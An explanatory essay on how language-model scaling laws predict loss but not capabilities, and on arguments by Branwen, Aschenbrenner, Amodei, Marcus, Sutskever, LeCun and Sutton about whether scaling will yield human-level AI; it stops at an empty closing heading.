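# Why language models gain abilities from scale that nobody can fully explain, and what this means for forecasting when they surpass humans

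## What scaling laws predict and what they leave out

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, such as a sentence, a question or unfinished code. It computes how probable each possible next fragment is, and by choosing fragments one after another it produces essays, proofs and software. These models have improved quickly since 2020, largely because developers made them bigger and trained them on more text. Some of that improvement follows simple formulas, called scaling laws, that let developers estimate one measure of a model's quality before training it. Nobody has an equally good formula for what the finished model will be able to do, and nobody can fully explain how it works. Forecasters therefore have to estimate when models will surpass people without such a formula or a full explanation.

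### How a language model is made

Models handle text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a collection of web pages containing 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which passes through many layers of multiplication and addition. The adjustable numbers in those layers are the model's parameters. The largest model in the 2020 experiments had 1.5 billion parameters. The model in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) has 1 trillion, of which about 35 billion are active for any one token.

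The parameters start out random, so the model's first predictions are worthless. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, repeats the same steps an enormous number of times. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text and compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the actual next token. It then calculates, for every parameter, whether a slight increase or decrease would have made the right token more probable, and shifts the parameter a little in that direction.

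A pretrained model can continue any kind of text but has no particular tendency to be useful. In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, the model produces answers, a human rating or an automatic check determines each answer's reward, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make highly rewarded answers more likely. For mathematics and programming, the check can be as simple as comparing the final answer with a known one or running the code.

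People write the training program, select the text and decide how many layers the model has, but no one picks the value of any parameter. Anyone with the file can print all trillion values. They have no labels, and a skill such as translating French is not stored in any single one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) states that the strategies a model learns arrive "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Researchers have since worked out parts of how these models work, but no one has a complete account of even one large model.

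### Loss, compute and power laws

Loss is the average error a model makes when it predicts the next token. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. For a single token, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if the model gave that token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave it one half, and 10.8 if it gave equal probability to each of 50,257 tokens.

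Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. For training, a useful estimate is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition), and calculating the corrections takes about four more.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained many models of different sizes and found that loss fell along a power law. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95, almost regardless of the model's starting size, provided that data did not run short. The exponent was 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%. The compute trend held over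 eight orders of magnitude. By comparison, changing the ratio of a model's width to its depth fortyfold had only a slight effect on loss. Kaplan and colleagues added that the curve had to flatten before the loss reached zero.

Their formulas contained no such flattening. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put it in. At DeepMind they trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final losses with

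L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. It is above zero because text is not fully determined by what precedes it. Even a perfect predictor could not be sure, for example, which colour a stranger will name as a favourite. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Fitting the curve to the measured losses gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

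For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the size penalty is 406.4 divided by (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34, or 0.083. The data penalty is 410.7 divided by (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28, or 0.163. Adding the floor gives a loss of about 1.94. Making both the model and the training text ten times larger takes a hundred times the compute. The penalties then fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss to about 1.81.

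A hundredfold increase in spending therefore lowers the loss by 0.12 nats. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 14% to about 16%, and no model can exceed about 18%. This small gain halves the avoidable part of the loss, which is the part above the floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published exponents. It finds values near 0.05 in nearly all studies that leave out the floor, and derives about 0.154 from Hoffmann's constants for the part above it. The measurements behind the two kinds of exponent look much alike on a chart, but the exponents imply very different amounts of room for improvement.

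### How well the curves forecast

The 70-billion-parameter model in the example is Chinchilla, which DeepMind built to test the formula. Kaplan's results had implied that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model and text should grow in equal proportion. DeepMind's previous flagship, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, and under the formula the data penalty accounts for more than four-fifths of its avoidable loss. Chinchilla used a similar amount of compute, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, and beat Gopher on most tests. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching from Kaplan's allocation to Hoffmann's helped as much as multiplying compute by 1.75 for small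 models and by 4 for the largest of that period.

The 2020 scaling laws fit their own data closely but were a poor guide. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed this to Kaplan's team using the same training schedule for runs of every length. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) reproduced the disagreement between the two teams' results by changing which parameters they counted.

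*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the 2022 formula to 240 of the original data points, recovered from a published chart. The new constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. The original optimisation had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents for publication had increased the error. The corrected constants imply about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, whereas the original constants imply about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supported the practical guidance.

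| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (operations) | Loss with the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss with the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times Chinchilla in both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 1.89 |

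The two sets of constants give nearly the same predicted loss for models that existed in 2022, but their predictions differ more for the hypothetical larger one. The older constants give it a loss slightly below 1.8172, a limit that loss can approach but never reach under the newer constants.

Even so, careful teams have accurately forecast the loss of large models from much smaller ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known case. The company fitted a power law in compute, with a floor, to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and measured loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss matched the forecast. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, data or compute, so outsiders could not repeat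 the forecast.

An open project called Marin has since made a similar forecast in public, registering it in advance. The model card marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* reports that the team predicted the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter run to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the run itself. *Meta Models* (2026) later scored forecasts for seven of the project's larger runs. The team's own forecasts were off by 0.018 nats on average. A plain fit of Hoffmann's formula to the project's smaller runs was off by 0.149, more than the entire gain from the hundredfold increase in the worked example, though this comparison is rough because the two losses are on different text. The team's accuracy evidently takes more than the formula. Much of it comes from a training recipe that behaves the same way at every size and from knowing how to fit the curve.

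A good fit to small training runs does not guarantee a good forecast for larger ones. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that fit the data at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When the resulting curves were extrapolated to 300 times the largest run, their estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. The errors in predicted loss can still be small, because the curve is so flat. Near the bottom of the worked example, an error of 0.03 nats corresponds to about six times the compute. That uncertainty is tolerable for a developer who wants to know whether a planned run will go well, but harder to accept for a forecaster who wants a date, because the date depends on how long it takes to assemble the compute.

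All these forecasts depend on a narrow set of conditions. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay based on practical experience of training models, limits the clean relationship to the number of parameters and loss on held-out text, with a fixed mixture of data. If the mixture or the training method changes, so do the constants, and there is no settled theory for working out the new ones. Researchers have proposed several explanations of the power law. Liu, who offers one of them, still calls the laws "intrinsically empirical" in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* and wonders whether they might fail beyond the sizes that anyone has tested. Barkeshli and colleagues add that Hoffmann's two-penalty formula lacks theoretical support and often fits worse than the alternatives.

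Developers have also moved away from the conditions the formula describes. Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a company that will run a model billions of times wants it small. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers now train small models on far more text than that ratio suggests. The formula also covers only pretraining, while Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, see improvements coming increasingly from later stages, according to a summary in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Microsoft AI reports that its reinforcement learning brought steady gains over long runs, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the effort. Those gains were in rewards and test scores, which Hoffmann's constants don't predict.

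### Loss, scores, capabilities and the human level

People often conflate four things when they argue about AI progress. Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token. A benchmark score is its result on one fixed set of tasks. A capability is a kind of task the model can do, such as writing working programs, regardless of which test is used to check it. Performance above the human level means that the model does a kind of task better than some group of people.

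Lower loss usually brings higher benchmark scores. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 kinds of text in a standard collection, mathematical text included, and its average on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, was more than 7 percentage points higher. Yet it scored lower than Gopher in college mathematics (32% against 37%) and econometrics (38.6% against 43%). Each subject has few questions, so some of this may be noise. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) showed that, within a single experimental set-up, loss on held-out text alone could predict benchmark scores, however the models had been trained. Those models had at most 600 million parameters, and part of the comparison used benchmarks rewritten as next-token prediction, which makes the score more like a loss. Scores on the original tasks can stay near chance while loss falls, and they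 are harder to forecast. After successfully predicting GPT-4's loss, OpenAI still wrote that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict".

A benchmark score may also misrepresent what a model can do for other reasons. The questions may have been in the model's training text. OpenAI found that parts of one benchmark were in GPT-4's training text and dropped that benchmark from its results. Tests of what sounds like the same skill can also give different results. GPT-4 solved 67% of the short Python exercises in a benchmark called HumanEval, and 31 of 41 easy problems from the practice site Leetcode, but only 3 of the 45 hard ones. Whether it "could program" in 2023 depended on which test one had in mind. Later models have far surpassed those results, but the same ambiguity now arises with harder tasks.

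Comparing models with people also requires choosing which people. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile of human candidates, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the 10th. In programming contests on the site Codeforces, both models were below the 5th percentile. Both were at the 54th on the writing part of the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, and GPT-4 did slightly worse than GPT-3.5 on one school mathematics competition. Nobody could have predicted from a single loss figure which of these results would improve.

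The scaling law L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b doesn't specify the loss at which a model would match a human expert. Its floor, E, is the lowest loss that any predictor, human or machine, could reach on next-token prediction, whereas forecasts about surpassing humans compare models with lawyers, programmers and mathematicians at work. To turn a predicted loss into a predicted date, a forecaster has to link loss to scores, scores to capabilities, and capabilities to what those people can do. If we knew how scale produces abilities, we might be able to derive these links, or at least see where they would fail. For now, forecasters have only the links that held for earlier models, and must decide how much to infer from them about models not yet built.

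## The case for forecasting from trends without knowing the mechanism

Some researchers agree that nobody can explain what a large model has learned, but think the trends from earlier models are good enough to extrapolate. Loss, test scores and computing budgets have followed steady trends for years, and these researchers expect them to continue. The boldest version of this view is the scaling hypothesis, which the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen set out in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), shortly after OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Its strong form is that once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they can simply train larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on varied data. Other researchers claim only that trends are the best guide available.

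The argument runs as follows:

1. To predict text well, a model must represent whatever produced the text, including facts, arithmetic and people's beliefs.
2. Loss falls smoothly as compute, parameters and data grow, and has done so over many orders of magnitude.
3. As loss falls, models can do more.
4. Developers will keep investing, so models will keep gaining abilities.
5. The pace of past gains therefore gives a rough date for human-level performance.

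### From predicting text to understanding it

Branwen follows an imaginary model through training and tracks its loss in bits per character (a bit is 0.69 nats). Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter occurs lowers the loss to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to between 3 and 4. Near 2 bits, the model has learned which words go together and in what order, and its sentences start to make sense. The remaining errors are harder to fix and barely affect the average. Always picking the right pronoun for a woman called Janelle, instead of guessing between "he" and "she", lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering ten sentences later that someone in a story has died lowers it by far less. On this account, much of what people call reasoning comes from the last small improvements, so a hundredfold increase in compute might matter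 a great deal even if it lowers the loss by only 0.12 nats.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the same argument in *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2023). His example was a test that psychologists give to children, in which Mary leaves an object in a room and Chuck removes it without her seeing. To continue the story correctly, a model has to keep track of what Mary believes as well as where the object is.

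A model can memorise sums for a while, but with enough varied examples the table of answers becomes too big, and the most compact way to predict them is to add. Branwen grants that a table of tens of thousands of memorised sums may take up no more of a network than a general method of addition. But there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers and 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers.

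Branwen had nonetheless found the argument unconvincing for years. It shows that an ideal predictor would have to understand the world, but not that any affordable training run would produce something close to one. Training might need more text than exists, or models might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. He changed his mind more because of GPT-3 than because of the argument itself. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than its predecessor and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to.

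The argument also doesn't establish what loss corresponds to human ability. Branwen put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and asked how anyone could deny understanding to a model that predicted *every* string as well as a person does. Matching people's average loss is a much weaker condition. Chinchilla's estimated loss of 1.94 nats per token is about 0.65 bits per character, assuming 4.3 characters per token as in the text Kaplan's team used in 2020. The comparison with people is crude, because the human estimates come from other text and range from 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. But it suggests that Chinchilla, which scored 32% in college mathematics, predicts text about as well as people do on average. Presumably its better predictions of names, dates and stock phrases offset its worse predictions where the text depended on logic.

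### From falling loss to a date

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and co-founded Anthropic, bases his case on how regular the curves are. In a talk, *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI* (2025), he called them "as precise as anything that you see in physics or astronomy" and argued that a pattern that has held over many orders of magnitude will probably hold for a good while longer. He sees the same regularity in reinforcement learning. He cites Andy Jones, who trained programs to play the board game Hex and found that their playing strength rose in straight lines as he added compute. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026), Amodei reported that Anthropic sees such trends on a wide variety of tasks. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that no scaling law for reinforcement learning was publicly known, so outsiders have less to check than they had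 for pretraining.

Predicting ability from loss requires another fit, between loss and task accuracy. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* plots the accuracy of GPT-3 models on 11 categories of task against their loss, then uses the 2020 scaling laws to project the loss of larger models. The method works only if the relation between loss and accuracy stays the same beyond the measured range.

*From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is the best-known attempt to use trends to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. He defines AGI as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He measures progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. If a new method gives the same result with a tenth of the compute, effective compute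 has grown tenfold.

For hardware, he used figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It estimated that training took about 4 × 10²¹ operations for GPT-2 in 2019, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Including algorithmic gains, he estimated the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). For the four years to the end of 2027, he expected 2 or 3 more from computing clusters and 1 to 3 from algorithms, with a best guess of about 5 in total. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as working through a problem step by step. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and argued that another jump of that size would probably produce models that outperform experts.

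The compute figures estimate a measurable quantity, but the school ages are an analogy, which Aschenbrenner himself called highly imperfect. The calculation doesn't show that multiplying compute by the same factor always produces the same gain on a human scale.

Fast growth in compute makes the predicted date of AGI less sensitive to mistakes about how much compute it needs. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a forecaster who is wrong about the amount by a factor of ten is wrong about the date by only one year. At the pace of Moore's law in computer chips, which Aschenbrenner puts at 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade, the same mistake would shift the date by seven to ten years. He concludes that people should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude instead of years. Because developers are adding so many orders of magnitude of compute this decade, he thinks AGI is more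 likely to arrive in this decade than in any later one. He expects spending to approach what companies and economies can afford by the early 2030s, so if AGI has not arrived by then, it may be a long way off.

### The Bitter Lesson

The view also draws on *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation had beaten methods built on human expertise. The program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. About 20 years later, search and self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and general methods also won in computer vision. Sutton's explanation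 was that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so expert knowledge helps within one research project, but methods that can use more computation overtake it over longer periods.

He added that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so researchers should build systems that can make discoveries instead of building in what people have already discovered. If he is right, our inability to describe what a large model has learned is unsurprising and gives us no reason to expect the model to stop improving. Kaplan's slides for *Human Level AI by 2030?* quote both passages. Amodei considers the essay essentially the same as his 2017 memo, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". The memo's list of seven things that matter included raw compute, the quantity and breadth of data, and an objective that can keep scaling, but not clever new techniques.

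Sutton's cases are better evidence about which kind of method wins than about when it wins. He chose them in hindsight, two of the four are games with fixed rules, and none shows how much ability a given increase in computation produces. According to Patel, who interviewed him in 2025, Sutton also does not accept that language models fulfil his lesson.

### How much they claim

The people who hold this view differ in how much they think they can learn from a trend. Branwen extended the 2020 formula to a hypothetical GPT-4 with a thousand times GPT-3's compute and got a loss of 1.24. That is well below DeepMind's later floor of 1.69, though the two figures are for different text. Branwen wrote that he did not know which abilities such a model would gain, and had not heard of anyone who did.

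In his slides, Kaplan calls progress "predictable" but also describes AI as a field with almost no quantitative predictions. Both can be true if the first statement is about loss and the general direction of ability, and the second is about what particular systems will do. Amodei made the same distinction in 2023. He thought loss was sometimes predictable to several significant figures, whereas "specific abilities are actually very hard to predict". He had also come to doubt that there was a single human level, because models were entering the human range at different times for different tasks.

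In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd reviews forecasts he made without relying on a law. In March 2025 he argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more compute spent on each answer, and software that lets models act as agents. All four were still working in October 2026, but most of his numerical forecasts were too low. Epoch AI had found faster progress since 2024, and Todd could not tell whether it would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who extrapolates has to choose which past period to extrapolate from, and can't make that choice from the curve alone.

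The more modest claim, that trends forecast better than the alternatives, is easier to defend. Aschenbrenner gives the example of MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, which introduced it in 2021, reported that the best models solved about 5% of the problems and concluded that making models bigger would be an impractical way to do well. The best score was 50% about a year later and over 90% by 2024. The paper was partly right, since the model that reached 50% did so by voting among 64 attempts at each problem, and step-by-step reasoning also helped. But a forecast of rapid improvement would have been more accurate. Some sceptics now concede part of this. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) calls the extrapolations plausible but doubts the predicted speed and scale of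 what follows.

### Gas laws and Moore's law

In 2020 Kaplan's team compared its formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing individual molecules. Robert Boyle published part of that law in 1662, reporting that halving the volume of a gas at a constant temperature doubles its pressure. People used the rule long before nineteenth-century physicists showed that it follows from the motion of colliding molecules. An average over a huge number of parts can obey a simple law even if nobody can follow the parts, and a model's loss is an average over a huge number of tokens.

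The derivation also explains why the law fails for dense or cold gases, since it assumes that molecules have no size and do not attract one another. Experimenters had already measured these failures, and in 1873 Johannes van der Waals accounted for them by including the molecules' size and attraction. Nobody could have worked out from Boyle's law alone that steam condenses into water. Kaplan's team hoped for a comparable theory to explain the scaling laws, but researchers have not yet agreed on one.

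A second difference is that engineers wanted to know the pressure of a gas for its own sake, but few people care about a model's loss except as a sign of what the model can do. Kaplan's team acknowledged this problem by comparing smooth improvement in loss to smooth economic growth, which gives no indication of the particular technologies behind it. Amodei compared loss to average weather, which forecasters can predict much better than the weather on one day. The gas analogy therefore supports forecasts of loss better than forecasts of abilities.

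Moore's law is closer to what AI forecasters want because it gives dates. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the interval to two years. The trend lasted for decades, although nobody knew in advance which inventions would sustain it. The roboticist Hans Moravec used similar curves to forecast that computing would be cheap enough for insect-level prototypes in the 2010s and for the first systems approaching human ability in the 2020s. In 2020, Branwen thought Moravec's forecast was holding up.

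Moore's law was partly a plan, since chip makers and their suppliers agreed on roadmaps that assumed the trend and timed their investments to meet it. AI spending is similar in some ways. Developers buy compute because they expect AI progress to stay on trend, and those purchases help keep it there. The trend is therefore vulnerable if investors stop believing in it.

Moore's law also slowed, as transistors became so small that shrinking them further was difficult and expensive. Engineers saw those limits coming because they understood transistors, but nobody understands language models well enough to say where their limits are, or whether they are near. According to Aschenbrenner, AI hardware still improved faster than Moore's law because designers specialised their chips and used less precise numbers. A forecaster who extended the trend in transistors would have underestimated the computing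 available for AI.

### Predictions that could fail

Several holders of the view have made predictions with dates.

| Prediction | Made by | Deadline | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, reinforcement learning, more compute per answer and agent software all keep bringing gains | Todd, 2025 | 2028 | His central claim |
| Models can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 2027 | "Strikingly plausible" |
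| Models do software engineering from start to finish | Amodei, early 2026 | Early 2028 | Very confident, barring outside shocks |
| AI is better than people at research in theoretical physics | Kaplan, 2024 | End of the decade | "Plausible" |
| A data centre holds the equivalent of "a country of geniuses" | Amodei, early 2026 | Early 2036 | 90% |

A prediction that something is plausible is hard to refute, because it can still be right if the thing doesn't happen. The underlying claims about scaling are easier to test. If they are right, larger, well-run training runs should keep reaching their forecast loss, and there should be no important kind of mental work that models remain unable to do as effective compute grows.

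It is less clear what would count as a failure of the trend. Asked what would convince him that the curve was bending, Kaplan said he would first suspect a mistake in the training, because in his experience that had repeatedly been the cause. This is a sensible rule for an engineer, but under it one disappointing model would not refute the trend. Amodei was more specific in 2023. He said that if a much bigger model in 2024 were no better, whatever architecture his company tried, he would conclude that next-word prediction was the wrong objective, because the rare words that matter most for a skill like programming get lost among the common ones. He would then turn to reinforcement learning. Developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning anyway, so a stall in pretraining could now be hard to see in the scores of finished models.

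The view could also prove too cautious. If ability depends on effective compute, progress should slow in the early 2030s, when Aschenbrenner expects spending to grow little faster than the economy. The one major exception he allows is that AI systems might by then be doing the research that improves algorithms.

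## The case that scaling language models will not yield general intelligence

Most critics of the scaling hypothesis accept that loss falls as compute grows and that language models are useful, but they don't accept that lower loss will lead to general intelligence. They think people have something that models don't gain from more training on text. They disagree about what it is, so they expect models to fail at different things.

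### Generalising beyond the training data

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks handle examples like those in their training data well and others badly. In an early experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. A person who sees 1010 paired with 1010 and 0100 paired with 0100 guesses that the output always equals the input, and so copies 1111 correctly. The network answered 1110, because it had never needed to produce a 1 in the last place. "Copy the input" is a rule about a variable, a symbol that can stand for any number. Marcus thinks general intelligence needs such rules as well as learned associations, so he favours neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with logic or program code.

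If he is right, more data widens the range of cases a model can handle, but the model still fails outside that range. This is hard to check when developers keep their training data secret, because a success could mean either that the model generalised or that the data contained something similar. Marcus was bolder in a 2022 essay, "Deep Learning is Hitting a Wall". He later told Communications of the ACM that it was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into the premise that scaling would lead to AGI, without getting it. Models have kept improving since. Williams thinks responsible sceptics should not confidently predict a wall.

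In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which wrote itself notes in a compact, algebra-like shorthand while playing unfamiliar games. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found this "extraordinarily vindicating", since he had campaigned for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade. Astra's use of symbols partly vindicates him, but there is no public evidence that anyone built the shorthand into it, and believers in scaling would expect a network to pick up symbols through training. OpenAI has disclosed little about how the system works, so outsiders can't tell whether the shorthand was built in or learned.

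Marcus still doubts that the ability is robust. He expects models to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended work. At the time, he knew of no AI that had completed any of the ten tasks in his 2024 bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. The tasks include discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize, so a model could fail all ten and still be very capable.

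Ilya Sutskever shares the worry about generalisation, and his view carries weight because he co-founded OpenAI and helped to start the era of scaling. In November 2025 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and he thought research was now returning, with much bigger computers. He said scaling had given companies a recipe with predictable returns, but the supply of text was finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

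He was puzzled that models did so well on tests and so poorly at some ordinary work. A model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one and, when told about that, bring back the first. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world. Another student who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well will probably have the better career. He suggested that developers had been training models like the first student, by building reinforcement learning tasks that resembled the tests.

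Sutskever soon clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. Rising test scores therefore don't refute him, but a model that could learn an unfamiliar job as quickly as a person does would. He expected someone to build such a model within 5 to 20 years, and his company, Safe Superintelligence, is trying to. *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* (גלעד, 2026) reports that its first product is meant to overcome the memory limits of existing models and adapt to each user in real time. The company has raised $7 billion, and SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that it will use some of Nvidia's newest hardware, so an age of research evidently still needs a lot of compute.

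### Learning about the world from text

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks text is the wrong training material for general intelligence. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which builds what he calls world models. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he explained at a conference in July 2026 why he considers language models a dead end. He often compares a model's training data with what a small child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in total. A large language model trains on a similar amount of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. Much of what the child sees is repetitive, so the two figures don't represent equal amounts of information, but they show how much experience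 never reaches a model that learns only from text.

A world model, in LeCun's sense, predicts what will happen given the present state of the world and a possible action. A system with one can compare plans before acting. Predicting every pixel of a video would be hopeless, because nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move, so his designs predict a simplified description that omits such details.

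He also used to argue that errors compound. Suppose each token a model writes has a probability *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course. If the errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at one in a thousand, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than one in 20,000 for 10,000 tokens. The calculation is correct, but it wrongly assumes that models can't recover from errors. Models trained to reason can notice a mistake and go back, and they now write correct mathematical proofs and programs far longer than the formula predicts for any plausible *e*.

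LeCun's recent statements are narrower. In Seoul in October 2026 he said that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, which involve predictable sequences, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), relaying a Korean newspaper, gives his evidence: no robot can do a new task without training, and no car can drive itself everywhere in all conditions, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. A fairer comparison would also count the teenager's many years of seeing and moving. But the gap in robotics is real, and it is what we would expect if his argument is right.

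LeCun's argument may matter less to forecasts of other kinds of work. The AI researchers and engineers in Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI work mostly on computers, so AGI in that sense could still arrive on schedule even if LeCun is right about robots. Researchers have also found that models trained on text build some internal representations of the things the text describes, so the question is whether those representations are good enough for the task at hand.

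### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, whose "Bitter Lesson" supporters of scaling like to quote, objects that a language model stops learning when its training ends. People and animals keep learning from the results of their actions all their lives. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he complains that researchers now speak of "continual learning" as a speciality, when "all learning is continual". According to the podcast's summary, he estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

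In a July 2026 speech, Sutton defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals by adapting behaviour, the Chinese reporter 金 (2026) writes in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*. Sutton argued that language models learn to imitate people but have no goal of their own, so they cannot tell from the results whether they acted well. He added that good human data is running out and that imitation cannot produce new knowledge, whereas an agent that learns from its own actions also creates new data. His examples were AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, and AlphaProof, which solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

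AlphaProof is an awkward example for Sutton, since Google DeepMind built it by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained language model. Today's commercial models also get rewards during reinforcement learning, so his point about goals applies better to pretraining alone than to the finished systems. His point about continual learning still applies, since a model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it.

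That month he founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. It aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, but Sutton thinks this can be fixed. His design, OaK (short for options and knowledge), would have an agent set itself small problems, learn a skill for solving each one, and then plan with those skills instead of single movements. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) reports that Sutton cannot yet build OaK and thinks AGI may take 5, 10 or even 20 years.

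He also says a world model should answer questions such as whether taking a certain job would make you happy, rather than simulate low-level physics. He put the chance that people will understand intelligence deeply at 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, according to 金 (2026), in *经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？*. These are forecasts of scientific understanding, which engineers may not need to build something that outperforms people.

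### A board game as a test of practice

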